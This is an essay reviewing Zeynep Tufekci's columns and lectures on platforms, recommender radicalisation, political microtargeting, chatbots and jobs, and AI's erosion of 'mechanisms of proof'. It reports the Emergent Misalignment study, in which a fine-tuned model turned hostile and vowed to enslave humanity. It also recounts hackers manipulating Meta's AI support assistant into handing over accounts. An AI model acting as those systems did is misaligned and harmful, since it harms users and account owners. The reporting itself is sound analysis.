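# Zeynep Tufekci on AI and technology: the New York Times column and the Insight newsletter

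## The column, the newsletter and the argument about platforms

Zeynep Tufekci is a Turkish-American sociologist at Princeton University who writes about technology and society, mostly in the opinion pages of The New York Times. She came to the subject through programming. As a teenager in Turkey, she worked for IBM and argued with colleagues around the world on the company's internal message boards, according to Substack's interview *Zeynep Tufekci offers an antidote to the attention economy*. She earned a sociology degree in Istanbul in 1995 and a doctorate at the University of Texas in 2004, then taught at the University of North Carolina and Columbia before Princeton. Her book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) is about protest movements that organise online.

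Her writing for the Times goes back at least to November 2012. In March 2021 she still called herself a contributing writer there, in a note on her old blog, Technosociology's *Where to find me now* (2021). By January 2022 she was writing of "my column", and Columbia University's *Meet Columbia Journalism School Faculty Tenured in 2022* dates the columnist's job to 2021, so the usual date of 2022 may be a few months late. Sources differ on her present title. Fulbright's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), an account of a lecture she gave in June 2026, calls her a "columnist". Princeton University's *Are we having the wrong AI nightmares?*, on the website of her AI and Society Lab, calls her an "opinion writer". Some mentions of her 2026 work call it a "guest essay", a label that usually means an outside contributor. She still writes opinion for the paper, but it is less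 clear whether she still holds a regular column.

Much of Tufekci's standing rests on a reputation for being right early. Ben Smith, then the Times's media columnist, listed her early calls in an August 2020 profile, and she quoted the list in the first post of her newsletter, Insight. In 2011 she said that people were oversimplifying the case for Twitter as a driver of social movements. She warned in 2012 that coverage of school shootings could inspire more of them, in 2013 that Facebook could fuel ethnic cleansing, and in 2017 that YouTube's recommendations could radicalise people. She became famous during the pandemic, above all for a March 2020 Times piece that argued for masks while the main health agencies still advised the public against them. Smith's list leaves out any predictions she got wrong, however, and it included the YouTube warning when researchers had only begun to test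 it.

She started Insight in late 2020 as a place for longer and less certain arguments than social media allows. One feature, The Counter, paid other writers to attack her positions. The newsletter is a poor guide to her views on AI. Of the nine posts between late December 2021 and February 2023, six concerned Covid or bird flu, one was a memoir of her grandmother, one discussed privacy after the expected end of *Roe v. Wade*, and one discussed the money to be made from lying. The newest, *Who should worry about H5N1?* (Tufekci, 2023), mentioned ChatGPT once, in a list of things her column had covered. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, counted 109 issues and in May 2026 listed none after that post. Tufekci explains in *About Insight* that she took the Times job and suspended subscriptions. Her work on generative AI is in the column and, more recently, in lectures.

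A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Generative AI is the wider class of systems that produce text, images, sound or video. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary, and people who disagree about when it will arrive often mean different things by it. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Tufekci's older work is about a more modest technology, the machine-learning systems that select which advertisement, post or video a person sees next.

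### From smart campaigns to persuasion architecture

In November 2012, while much of the press was admiring the data operation behind Barack Obama's re-election, Tufekci published "Beware the Smart Campaign" in the Times. Obama's campaign manager, Jim Messina, had championed a "persuasion score" that ranked voters by how open they were to persuasion. In *My NYT Op-Ed*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, she asked what data campaigns hold on voters, how they use it, and what rights voters have over it. She thought that combining large data sets with better social science was new and a danger to public debate.

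One reader, Benjamin Mako Hill, replied with an objection that has held up well. He said campaigns had always manipulated people, with negative advertisements and photo opportunities. He argued that the new methods were worse only if they worked better, and he was not convinced they worked much better.

Five years later, in the TED talk *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, Tufekci expanded the worry about campaigns into a general account of platforms. The talk begins with data collection. Facebook keeps what people post, their private messages, the places they log in from and even text they type and then delete, and it buys more from data brokers.

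Tufekci next illustrates inference with a company that wants to sell plane tickets to Las Vegas. It once would have guessed at a likely group, such as men between 25 and 35. Now a learning algorithm uses the records of past buyers to find what they have in common, then applies the pattern to strangers. Nobody writes the rule, and nobody can read it afterwards because it is stored in enormous tables of numbers. The system might therefore find that people with bipolar disorder are easiest to sell to just before a manic phase, and the company would never know. Tufekci said that a computer scientist who heard this example told her he had predicted mania from social media posts before clinical symptoms appeared, and had not published the result.

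The third step is targeting people individually and out of public view. Supermarkets put sweets by the till at a child's eye level, which Tufekci calls a "persuasion architecture", but every customer gets the same sweets and everyone can see them. Online, a seller can tailor the offer to one person's weakness and show it on a private screen. In one of her political examples, ProPublica reporters spent about $30 to aim Facebook advertisements at people whose profiles marked them as antisemites, and Facebook suggested ways to widen the audience. In another, Donald Trump's 2016 campaign described using posts visible only to chosen recipients to discourage some of Hillary Clinton's likely supporters, including Black men in Philadelphia, from voting.

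Attention is central to Tufekci's argument about platforms. A platform funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay, so it orders posts and videos to keep them there. Tufekci objected to this business model, but did not accuse the people who run the companies of wanting a polarised country. She argued that the model leads them to build tools of surveillance and persuasion that a government or a demagogue can later use. In her view, people may not notice this kind of tyranny, whereas they know what they are resisting when it is open.

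Solid evidence supports the inference step, though accuracy varies by trait. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, analyzed the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85 percent of the time. For whether a person's parents had separated, a trait Tufekci listed among those that algorithms infer "quite easily", the figure was 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. She returned to the subject in Insight in May 2022, arguing that a system might pick out women who were probably pregnant and that police or activists could buy the list. A reporter had just paid $160 for a week of aggregate location data on visitors to more than 600 Planned Parenthood facilities. An inference can cause this kind of harm without being very accurate,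 as long as it narrows the list of suspects.

The step from inference to influence is weaker. Near the end of the talk, Tufekci said that either Facebook is a half-trillion-dollar con and its advertisements don't work, or its power over people should alarm us. But advertisements can work without giving Facebook that much power. An advertisement that persuades one extra person in a thousand to buy boots can pay for itself, while a similar advertisement for a candidate may do next to nothing, because most voters already have a side and hear from the other one all the time. How much platforms can influence people has to be measured separately from a company's share price.

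The best-known version of the argument is Tufekci's March 2018 Times essay "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer". While studying Trump's rallies in 2016, she had watched videos of them on YouTube, and the site began to autoplay white supremacist material, each video more extreme than the last. Clinton and Sanders videos led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and a video about vegetarianism led to one about veganism. Her explanation was that the algorithm served slightly more hardcore videos because they kept people on the site longer. CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018) reported her comparison of the site to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food until customers' tastes adjust and they want more of it. She wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", a line that *Recommending Algorithms*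 (Gold, 2018) and many others quoted.

### What she would change

Tufekci admitted in the TED talk that she had no simple recipe. Her remedies have changed over time, but she has consistently distrusted leaving the matter to individuals or to the companies. After the 2012 essay, Princeton CITP's *Smart Campaigns, Meet Smart Voters* (2012) suggested ad blockers and cookie controls to make tracking harder. Ten years later she thought such efforts would do far too little, and wanted the law to severely limit what data companies may collect and what they may do with it. She has also criticised the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, for turning a public problem into a matter of individual consent. In the 2026 lecture she spoke of "digital pollution" that companies do not have to clean up.

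Tufekci had already made the comparison with pollution in *It's the (Democracy-Poisoning) Golden Age of Free Speech*, a Wired essay of January 2018. She pointed out that the United States had outlawed lead in paint and petrol by political decision, and said that Mark Zuckerberg alone should not write the rules for online speech. Later that year, in *Yes, Big Platforms Could Change Their Business Models* (Tufekci, 2018), she blamed the business model that Facebook, Google and Twitter shared. She also made much smaller proposals, suggesting in Scientific American's *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Has a Dark Side* (2019) that schools could ask for laptops without YouTube, or with its recommendations switched off.

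Her October 2022 column on the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones dealt directly with speech, and in it she was more cautious than many critics of the platforms. She opposed bans on misinformation and didn't want governments or companies to judge truth hastily. She preferred to target the profits from lying and to add friction, meaning anything that slows the spread of a post. In May 2023 she and five co-authors called for an international panel on digital technology like the IPCC, which assesses climate science for governments; the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard lists the piece. The proposal fits the evidence on her own claims fairly well, because outsiders have had to work out what platforms do with little help from the companies.

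### Did YouTube radicalise its viewers?

Tufekci's test was informal. Morris (2018), in the Fortune article *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called it unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had come to similar conclusions. Checking the claim properly requires separating what the system recommends, what people then watch, and what watching does to them. Most of the research also describes a different system from the one she watched in 2016, because YouTube has since changed its recommendations. In January 2019 it said it would recommend less "borderline" material, which it expected to affect under 1 percent of videos. That December it reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's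 promotion of conspiracy videos*, collected some eight million recommendations over 15 months and found a smaller lasting drop, of about 40 percent. Chaslot is a former Google engineer who had backed Tufekci's account.

The early audits disagreed. Ribeiro, Ottoni, West and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, tracked the people who commented on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. Many of those commenting on white nationalist videos had earlier commented only on milder ones, which looks like the path Tufekci described. But comments can't show what led people along it. When the researchers simulated YouTube's recommendations, they could reach the most extreme channels through suggested channels but not through suggested videos. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2020), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, classified about 800 political channels and found that recommendations tended to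 lead away from the fringe, towards mainstream news. However, they gathered the data without logging in, so they could not see what YouTube recommended to somebody with a history of watching fringe videos, which was the situation Tufekci had described.

Records of what real people watched are better evidence. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian, Clauset and colleagues, 2021) used the browsing histories of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, so most of its data predates YouTube's change. Far-right videos had a small audience, whose members often arrived from other websites and read similar material elsewhere. They did not drift towards more extreme videos as a session went on. Of all the studies, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the 2018 essay, because it covers the period and the behaviour the essay was about.

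In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record the recommendations 1,181 people saw and what they clicked on in 2020. About 6 percent watched anything from an extremist channel. Those who did were mostly already subscribers or followed links from outside YouTube, and had scored high on racial and gender resentment in earlier surveys. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels and rarely clicked on them. The researchers acknowledged that the 2019 change might be the reason.

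Experiments with automated accounts give part of the thesis some support. Haroon, Wojcieszak, Chhabra and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained about 100,000 fake users and followed the recommendations they received. YouTube recommended more videos that matched each account's politics. The share of videos from extremist or conspiracist channels stayed small but grew as the accounts followed more recommendations, most of all for accounts on the far right. However, these accounts clicked whatever came next, which people don't do. To address this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian, Rivera-Lanas and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave bots the histories of real users and then had them follow the recommendations. On average,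 the bots watched less partisan content than the people they copied, and the gap was widest for the heaviest partisans.

Tufekci probably saw what she reported, and she was early in asking what a recommender does when its only goal is to keep people watching. Read as a claim that the algorithm turned large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists, her essay has not held up. However, YouTube has some two billion users, so even a tiny fraction is a lot of people, and panel averages could miss them. YouTube also still hosts extremist material, helps its makers find an audience and in some cases pays them, which is the complaint in the Social Science Research Council's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, a digest of a Medium essay. That serious charge concerns the business as a whole, and switching off "up next" wouldn't address it.

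### Did targeting move voters?

In the TED talk, Tufekci cited Facebook's own experiments on voter turnout. On the day of the 2010 midterm elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked "I voted". Smaller groups saw the reminder without pictures or saw nothing. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss, Jones and colleagues (2012) matched a sample of users to public voting records and estimated that the experiment produced 340,000 additional votes. Tufekci reported this figure correctly, along with the 270,000 from a repeat in 2012, and compared both with the roughly 100,000 votes that decided the 2016 election.

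That comparison needs care because seeing the pictures raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.4 percentage points, and about 280,000 of the 340,000 votes are an estimated effect on friends of people who saw the message. The extra voters lived all over the country and belonged to both parties. To swing an election, Facebook would have had to show the reminder only to one side's supporters in the few close states. It could have done so, and as Tufekci said, outsiders would have had trouble finding out. The experiment shows that Facebook could raise turnout slightly, but nobody has shown that it did so to help a candidate.

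The evidence for persuasion is even weaker. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on whom people vote for in a general election. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people and found they moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect hardly differed between kinds of people, which suggests there is little to gain from matching the message to the voter.

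Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested targeting under favorable conditions. They tested messages in advance and used machine learning to choose one for each person. This beat the alternatives by 70 percent or more on average, though from a low base, and mainly on one of the two issues tested. They detected no further benefit from using more than one fact about a person. That result does not support the idea of a machine that combines thousands of data points to find somebody's private weakness.

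Her example of discouraging voters is harder to dismiss. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, Aggarwal, Allen, Coppock and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million campaign against Trump that ran on social media for eight months in 2020, in five closely fought states. Average turnout did not change. It rose by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by an estimated 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The fall was too uncertain to mean much alone, but the difference between the groups was just statistically significant. Effects of that size matter only when an election is very close, as several recent American ones have been.

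People who followed the campaign industry had said for years that it oversold itself. The Intercept (2015) noted that Obama had led Mitt Romney for almost all of the 2012 race, so nobody could say how much the data team contributed. Baldwin-Philippi (2019), in *Data campaigning*, found that scholars were much more divided about the power of data-driven campaigning than journalists and campaign staff were. According to Fulbright's account of the 2026 lecture, critics conceded within four years that Tufekci's 2012 warnings were "entirely correct". That seems fair for her warnings about secrecy, the trade in personal data and how open the system was to abuse. But the evidence so far supports Mako Hill's doubt, from 2012, that the methods change many votes.

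## Chatbots as plausibility engines, and the claim that AI will not take most jobs

A chatbot writes its own answers rather than picking among things people have made, as a recommender does. Tufekci thinks a chatbot's fluency misleads people about what they are dealing with. She made this argument in three Times columns. Two, from 2025, are about Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The third, from June 2026, is about jobs.

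### The Grok columns

In May 2025 Grok started bringing up a supposed genocide of white South Africans, whatever its users had asked about. Tufekci (2025), in *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk's Chatbot Lost Its Mind*, noted that Grok had largely debunked the same claim when a user asked about a video of a procession of crosses. She suspected that somebody had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation and that users normally can't see. She was alarmed that one engineer might be able to alter what millions of people believe. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that xAI had essentially confirmed her suspicion, though with few details, and had said that nobody authorised the change.

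Two months later Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Tufekci (2025), in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, recounted that Musk had asked his followers for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and that xAI had then told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. She called LLMs "plausibility engines" and said the text they learn from includes the worst of the internet. In her view, training one only on peer-reviewed science wouldn't solve the problem, because a plausible statement can still be false. Companies also can't program a model the way they program ordinary software. A system prompt is a guideline, so LLMs "can only be nudged, not controlled or directed". For example, when Google told Gemini in 2024 not to make its pictures of people too white and male, the model produced pictures of Black Nazis and female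 popes.

Tufekci's May column is about a company having too much control over its chatbot, and her July column is about it having too little. A commentary from the Prindle Institute supported the May column's concern, noting that a few extra prompts had changed Grok's output massively. Both concerns can be right, because a company can change a model's behavior a great deal without being able to predict the result. The phrase "only nudged" understates how much influence the company has.

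Tufekci's best evidence for unpredictability was a study she mentioned in one sentence. She wrote that after a little fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples) on something unrelated, OpenAI's chatbot praised Hitler and vowed to enslave humanity. The finding comes from *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared.

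Her summary was accurate, although it left out that most of the answers stayed normal. But the version with the security class fits poorly with her wider account. The code was the same in both cases and only the apparent intention behind it differed, so the model must have learned more than which strings of code are common.

### From plausibility to jobs

"The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact", published on 30 June 2026 and reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Don't get misled about AI, stop freaking out* (2026), bases a forecast about work on this view of chatbots. Tufekci wrote that LLMs do not test whether their outputs are correct or logical: "They can't, and they'll never be able to on their own." Companies can steer them with feedback from human raters, which also teaches them to flatter, and with system prompts, which have less effect as a chat gets longer.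 She concluded that LLMs will do many things astonishingly well but cannot do most jobs without "skidding into disaster here and there", and that no new model will change that.

She made an exception for verifiable domains, where an automatic process can check whether the output is right. Her example was coding, and she accepted that AI was already affecting coding jobs. But the work of surgeons, fourth-grade teachers and customer service staff cannot be checked this way, and she thought it would continue to need people. She still expected AI to destabilise society, perhaps more deeply than electricity changed it, but in some way other than replacing everybody.

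Some academics hold related views. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argued that it is a mistake to discuss large models mainly as intelligent agents, and compared them with earlier systems for organising information. The economist Nikos Askitas thinks the statistical limits of generative AI "will probably preserve an essential role for human judgment". His "probably" is a weaker claim than Tufekci's "never", and whether the argument works depends largely on that difference.

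### The Meta support assistant

Her main example of failure was Meta's AI support assistant. In March 2026 Meta announced it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the power to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Krebs on Security (2026) described the attack from a video that hackers had posted on Telegram. The hacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, requested a password reset, and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which let the hacker set a new password. Hackers took over the Obama White House account and a senior Space Force official's account and posted pro-Iranian messages on them.

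Tufekci's figure of more than 20,000 accounts is close, though perhaps slightly high. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April, six weeks before Meta discovered it. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, Meta's count may include some owners who had reset their own passwords. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) uses internal Meta documents to put the number of affected accounts at about 34,000, of which hackers breached 20,000 and changed the user names on more than 3,500.

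Tufekci wrote that such incidents "aren't the result of coding errors", but Meta says this one was. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, a company lawyer wrote that the assistant had worked properly, but that because of "a bug in a separate code path", the system had not checked that the email address supplied was the one on the account.

Meta has an obvious interest in clearing its AI of blame, but its explanation fits how the attack worked. A line or two of ordinary code can compare two email addresses, and a careful designer would put that check where no conversation could bypass it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also blamed the design, and said that nobody should set up a support bot that can hand over an account in one go. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, pointed out that people can trick human support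 staff too.

The assistant also displaced less human judgement than Tufekci implied. She described it as taking over from a customer service representative, but a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security said that recovering an Instagram account could take weeks of back-and-forth with an automated ticketing system. The episode is a good reason to criticise Meta for giving a dangerous power to an easily tricked system, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can't do customer service.

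NextDraft's *A Plausible Argument* quoted two more examples from the column: a McDonald's drive-through bot that added hundreds of dollars of chicken nuggets to an order, and an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly promised a customer a refund. That customer used the chatbot in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the case is probably weak evidence about LLMs of any kind, let alone those of 2026.

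### Can a text predictor reason?

Tufekci's argument is most open to objection where she infers what a model can do from how engineers train it. Predicting text well sometimes requires working things out. For example, a system that has to continue "387 times 46 is" will do best if it can multiply, because it can't have read every possible multiplication problem.

Besides training models to predict text, engineers use reinforcement learning on checkable problems. A model tries a problem many times, a program marks the answers, and the training makes whatever led to the right ones more likely. After enough of this, the model is no longer just estimating what a person would probably have written. Tufekci's June column covers feedback from human raters but omits this method, which accounts for much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The "reasoning models" that developers have trained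 this way since 2024 write out long workings before they answer and often catch their own mistakes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster at about the time these models appeared.

Results since June have made the word "never" harder to defend. In October 2026, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In December, the company published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant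 subspace problem?* (2026).

Tufekci could answer that mathematics falls under her exception because a computer can check a proof. That defends the forecast about jobs, but I don't think it defends the claim about reasoning.

A proof checker only tests the proofs it is given. Wrong proofs that look plausible vastly outnumber right ones, so a system that couldn't tell which steps follow from which would almost never produce a right one. With the invariant subspace problem, the model found the argument, and researchers and proof checkers then confirmed it. Tufekci's phrase "on their own" makes her claim easier to defend if she means that no model can guarantee its own output. But mathematicians can't guarantee theirs either, which is why journals have referees.

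A narrower version of her claim could still be right. Engineers can easily reward right answers only where something can check them, so the new abilities might not carry over to work that nobody can check. Epoch AI gave the same caveat about its own finding, saying that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

Reinforcement learning is also relevant to the July 2025 column's warning that AI-generated text was filling the internet and would become the next models' training data, "a sludge-generating machine feeding on its own sludge". Models have not deteriorated since. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,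 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Developers do train models on model output, but in code and mathematics they can check that output first and reward only what passes. Where checking is expensive or impossible, the warning could still prove right.

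### Work that is hard to mark

METR's tests of judgement are the best recent support for Tufekci. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, quoted the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

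The time horizon is a weaker guide to employment than it looks, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. However, Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their weakness on those tasks looks more like a lag than a permanent limit.

Medicine is a harder case for her argument. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, while generalist physicians scored 36 percent with reference materials and 22 percent without. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

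The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the doctors worked without the specialists or teams who would normally handle such cases in a hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and Microsoft plans to study real patients in a hospital. But two months before Tufekci's column, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had published a separate study in *Science* with a similar result, which Michigan Public described in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Much of the gain in Microsoft's data also came from stronger underlying models, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that upgrades would make no difference.

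Tufekci wrote about surgeons, who do much more than diagnose, but diagnosis is a clear case of judgement under uncertainty, and it doesn't fit neatly on either side of her line. No program can confirm a diagnosis at the bedside, but the answer often emerges later, and developers can train and test a model on old cases with known answers. In plenty of other work, people also find out the result afterwards, such as whether a customer bought or a repaired car starts.

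She partly acknowledged this. Near the end of the June column, she described the industry's "digital cages", conventional software that surrounds a model and checks its results, and said they could in theory "make most human jobs work more like coding". Her exception would then cover most of the economy.

### What has happened to jobs

Tufekci often points to radiologists, who people have predicted for years would be replaced by AI. In December 2025 she spoke at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, and *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* (Klenske, 2025) notes that the halls were full of people. The example is a fair reminder that AI can do one task well, such as reading a scan, without being able to take over a job. But it is weak evidence about the next ten years, or about occupations that involve fewer kinds of tasks.

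The wider figures mostly support her claim so far. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country with well over a million layoffs a month. The count depends on what companies choose to say, and it misses jobs that they never advertise. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), the journalist Brian Merchant argued that AI was mostly making workers miserable rather than replacing tens of millions of them.

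Young people may be the exception. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Neither result proves that AI is the cause. If it is, employers are leaving junior posts unfilled while keeping existing staff, which layoff counts would be slow to show.

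The pattern across occupations fits her theory less well than the totals do. Goldman saw AI holding down employment in parts of tech, as she would expect, but also in marketing, graphic design and customer service. Nobody can check an advertisement or a logo automatically, and customer service was one of her three examples of work that needs a human.

One reason may be that employers don't require a machine to avoid disasters. In the radiology talk, Tufekci said the question is whether AI is "good enough to use at scale", not whether it is better than a person. That standard is much easier to meet than the one in her June column. Meta, for example, said its automated support had raised the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts by 30 percent in a year. After the Instagram breach, it paused one password experiment and left its other AI support products running,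 according to the documents that Isaac and Tan obtained.

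## Good-enough AI and the loss of proof

Tufekci's broadest argument about AI also starts from the idea that it is "good enough to use at scale," but has little to do with jobs. She calls the technology Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence, meaning AI that is fast, cheap and useful enough to disrupt society without matching humans. She used the phrase in February 2025 in a Times column on the Chinese company DeepSeek and in a lecture at MIT. She makes the argument most fully in the lecture "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", which she gave in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and again in London in June 2026.

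Tufekci's argument begins with how institutions judge what they can't observe directly. An employer can't see whether an applicant really wants the job, so it looks for something that is hard to produce without wanting it. A tailored cover letter used to take an hour, and few people would spend that hour on a job they didn't care about. Tufekci calls such signs "mechanisms of proof". Once a chatbot can write the letter in seconds, the employer learns almost nothing from it. The *Executive Summary* of the AI and Society Lab at Princeton lists "load-bearing frictions" among the things that technologists overlook.

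The employer still has to choose somebody. In a synopsis of the NeurIPS talk, quoted in Mathew Ingram's newsletter *The Torment Nexus*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote that employers turn to other filters, such as the prestige of a candidate's university or personal connections. These may well be worse than the letter. Tufekci's claim is mainly about this transition, and she told the MIT audience that she was "not nostalgic for the past", according to The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks*.

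She names five things that people could once infer and increasingly can't: effort, authenticity, accuracy, sincerity and humanity. A school essay showed effort because a student had to do the reading and thinking to write it. A video showed that an event was authentic. A properly formatted citation in a court filing suggested that a lawyer had looked up the case, but lawyers have now cited cases that chatbots invented. A cover letter was a sign of sincerity. A fluent reply used to mean that a person had written it. Fulbright reported that Tufekci suggested in London that people might end up using iris scans to prove they are human, which would leave a few technology companies holding the biometric records of billions.

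Ingram relays an account in The Atlantic of a listener at NeurIPS who told Tufekci that he and others were already aware of such concerns about trust and truth. She answered that she mostly heard people in AI talk about mass unemployment and human extinction.

### Schools and fake videos

Tufekci had most of the idea two weeks after ChatGPT came out. In *What Would Plato Say About ChatGPT?* (Tufekci, 2022), published on 15 December, she pointed out that teachers assign essays because writing one teaches a student to research a topic, judge claims and put an argument together, and rarely because they want the essay itself. She recommended "flipping the classroom", so that students would do their research at home, with ChatGPT if they liked, then check its answers and write the essay in class with a teacher present.

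She also warned that flipped classrooms need more teachers, so poorer schools might have students handing in essays they didn't understand. Schools might instead buy plagiarism detectors and surveillance software, which she called a "fruitless arms race" that would produce false accusations. Tufekci worried more about work in this column than in her later ones. She expected AI to transform many occupations soon, and in the passage that the Berkman Klein Center excerpted, she called for policies to let people live with dignity "even if their skills have been superseded".

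After the television host Chris Cuomo shared a fake video of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez denouncing a jeans advertisement on the House floor, Ocasio-Cortez told him to use his critical thinking skills. In *The AOC deepfake was terrible. The proposed solution is delusional* (Tufekci, 2025), published in August, Tufekci argued that this advice was useless, because fakes would soon have no glitches to spot and a forger could generate dozens and keep the best. Cuomo could have checked the congressional record, but someone accused of keying a neighbour's car has no such record to point to, and a guilty person can say that a real video is fake. She had made that last point during the 2024 campaign, in *A.I. isn't sole problem; it's the disbelief it creates*, after Donald Trump claimed AI had produced a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris event.

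Her greater fear in the 2025 column was that governments would offer to solve the problem with rules requiring courts to accept only official recordings. She wanted technical ways for anyone to prove that a recording is genuine, such as cryptographic signatures made by the camera, before governments imposed their own solution.

Three days later Pfefferkorn (2025), a former litigator, replied in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI Deception* that the courts were coping. The committee on federal evidence rules had considered the problem since 2023 and decided in May 2025 that it didn't yet need a new rule. Few deepfakes had turned up in court, and lawyers had exposed them easily. Defendants in Washington, Pennsylvania and California had tried and failed to dismiss real videos as fake. This is good evidence against chaos in the courts as of mid-2025, but weaker evidence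 about disputes that never reach a judge, and video generation has improved since. Lawyers have always had to deal with forged documents, and a court can question the person who made a recording, which someone scrolling through a feed can't do.

### Cars, printing and religious war

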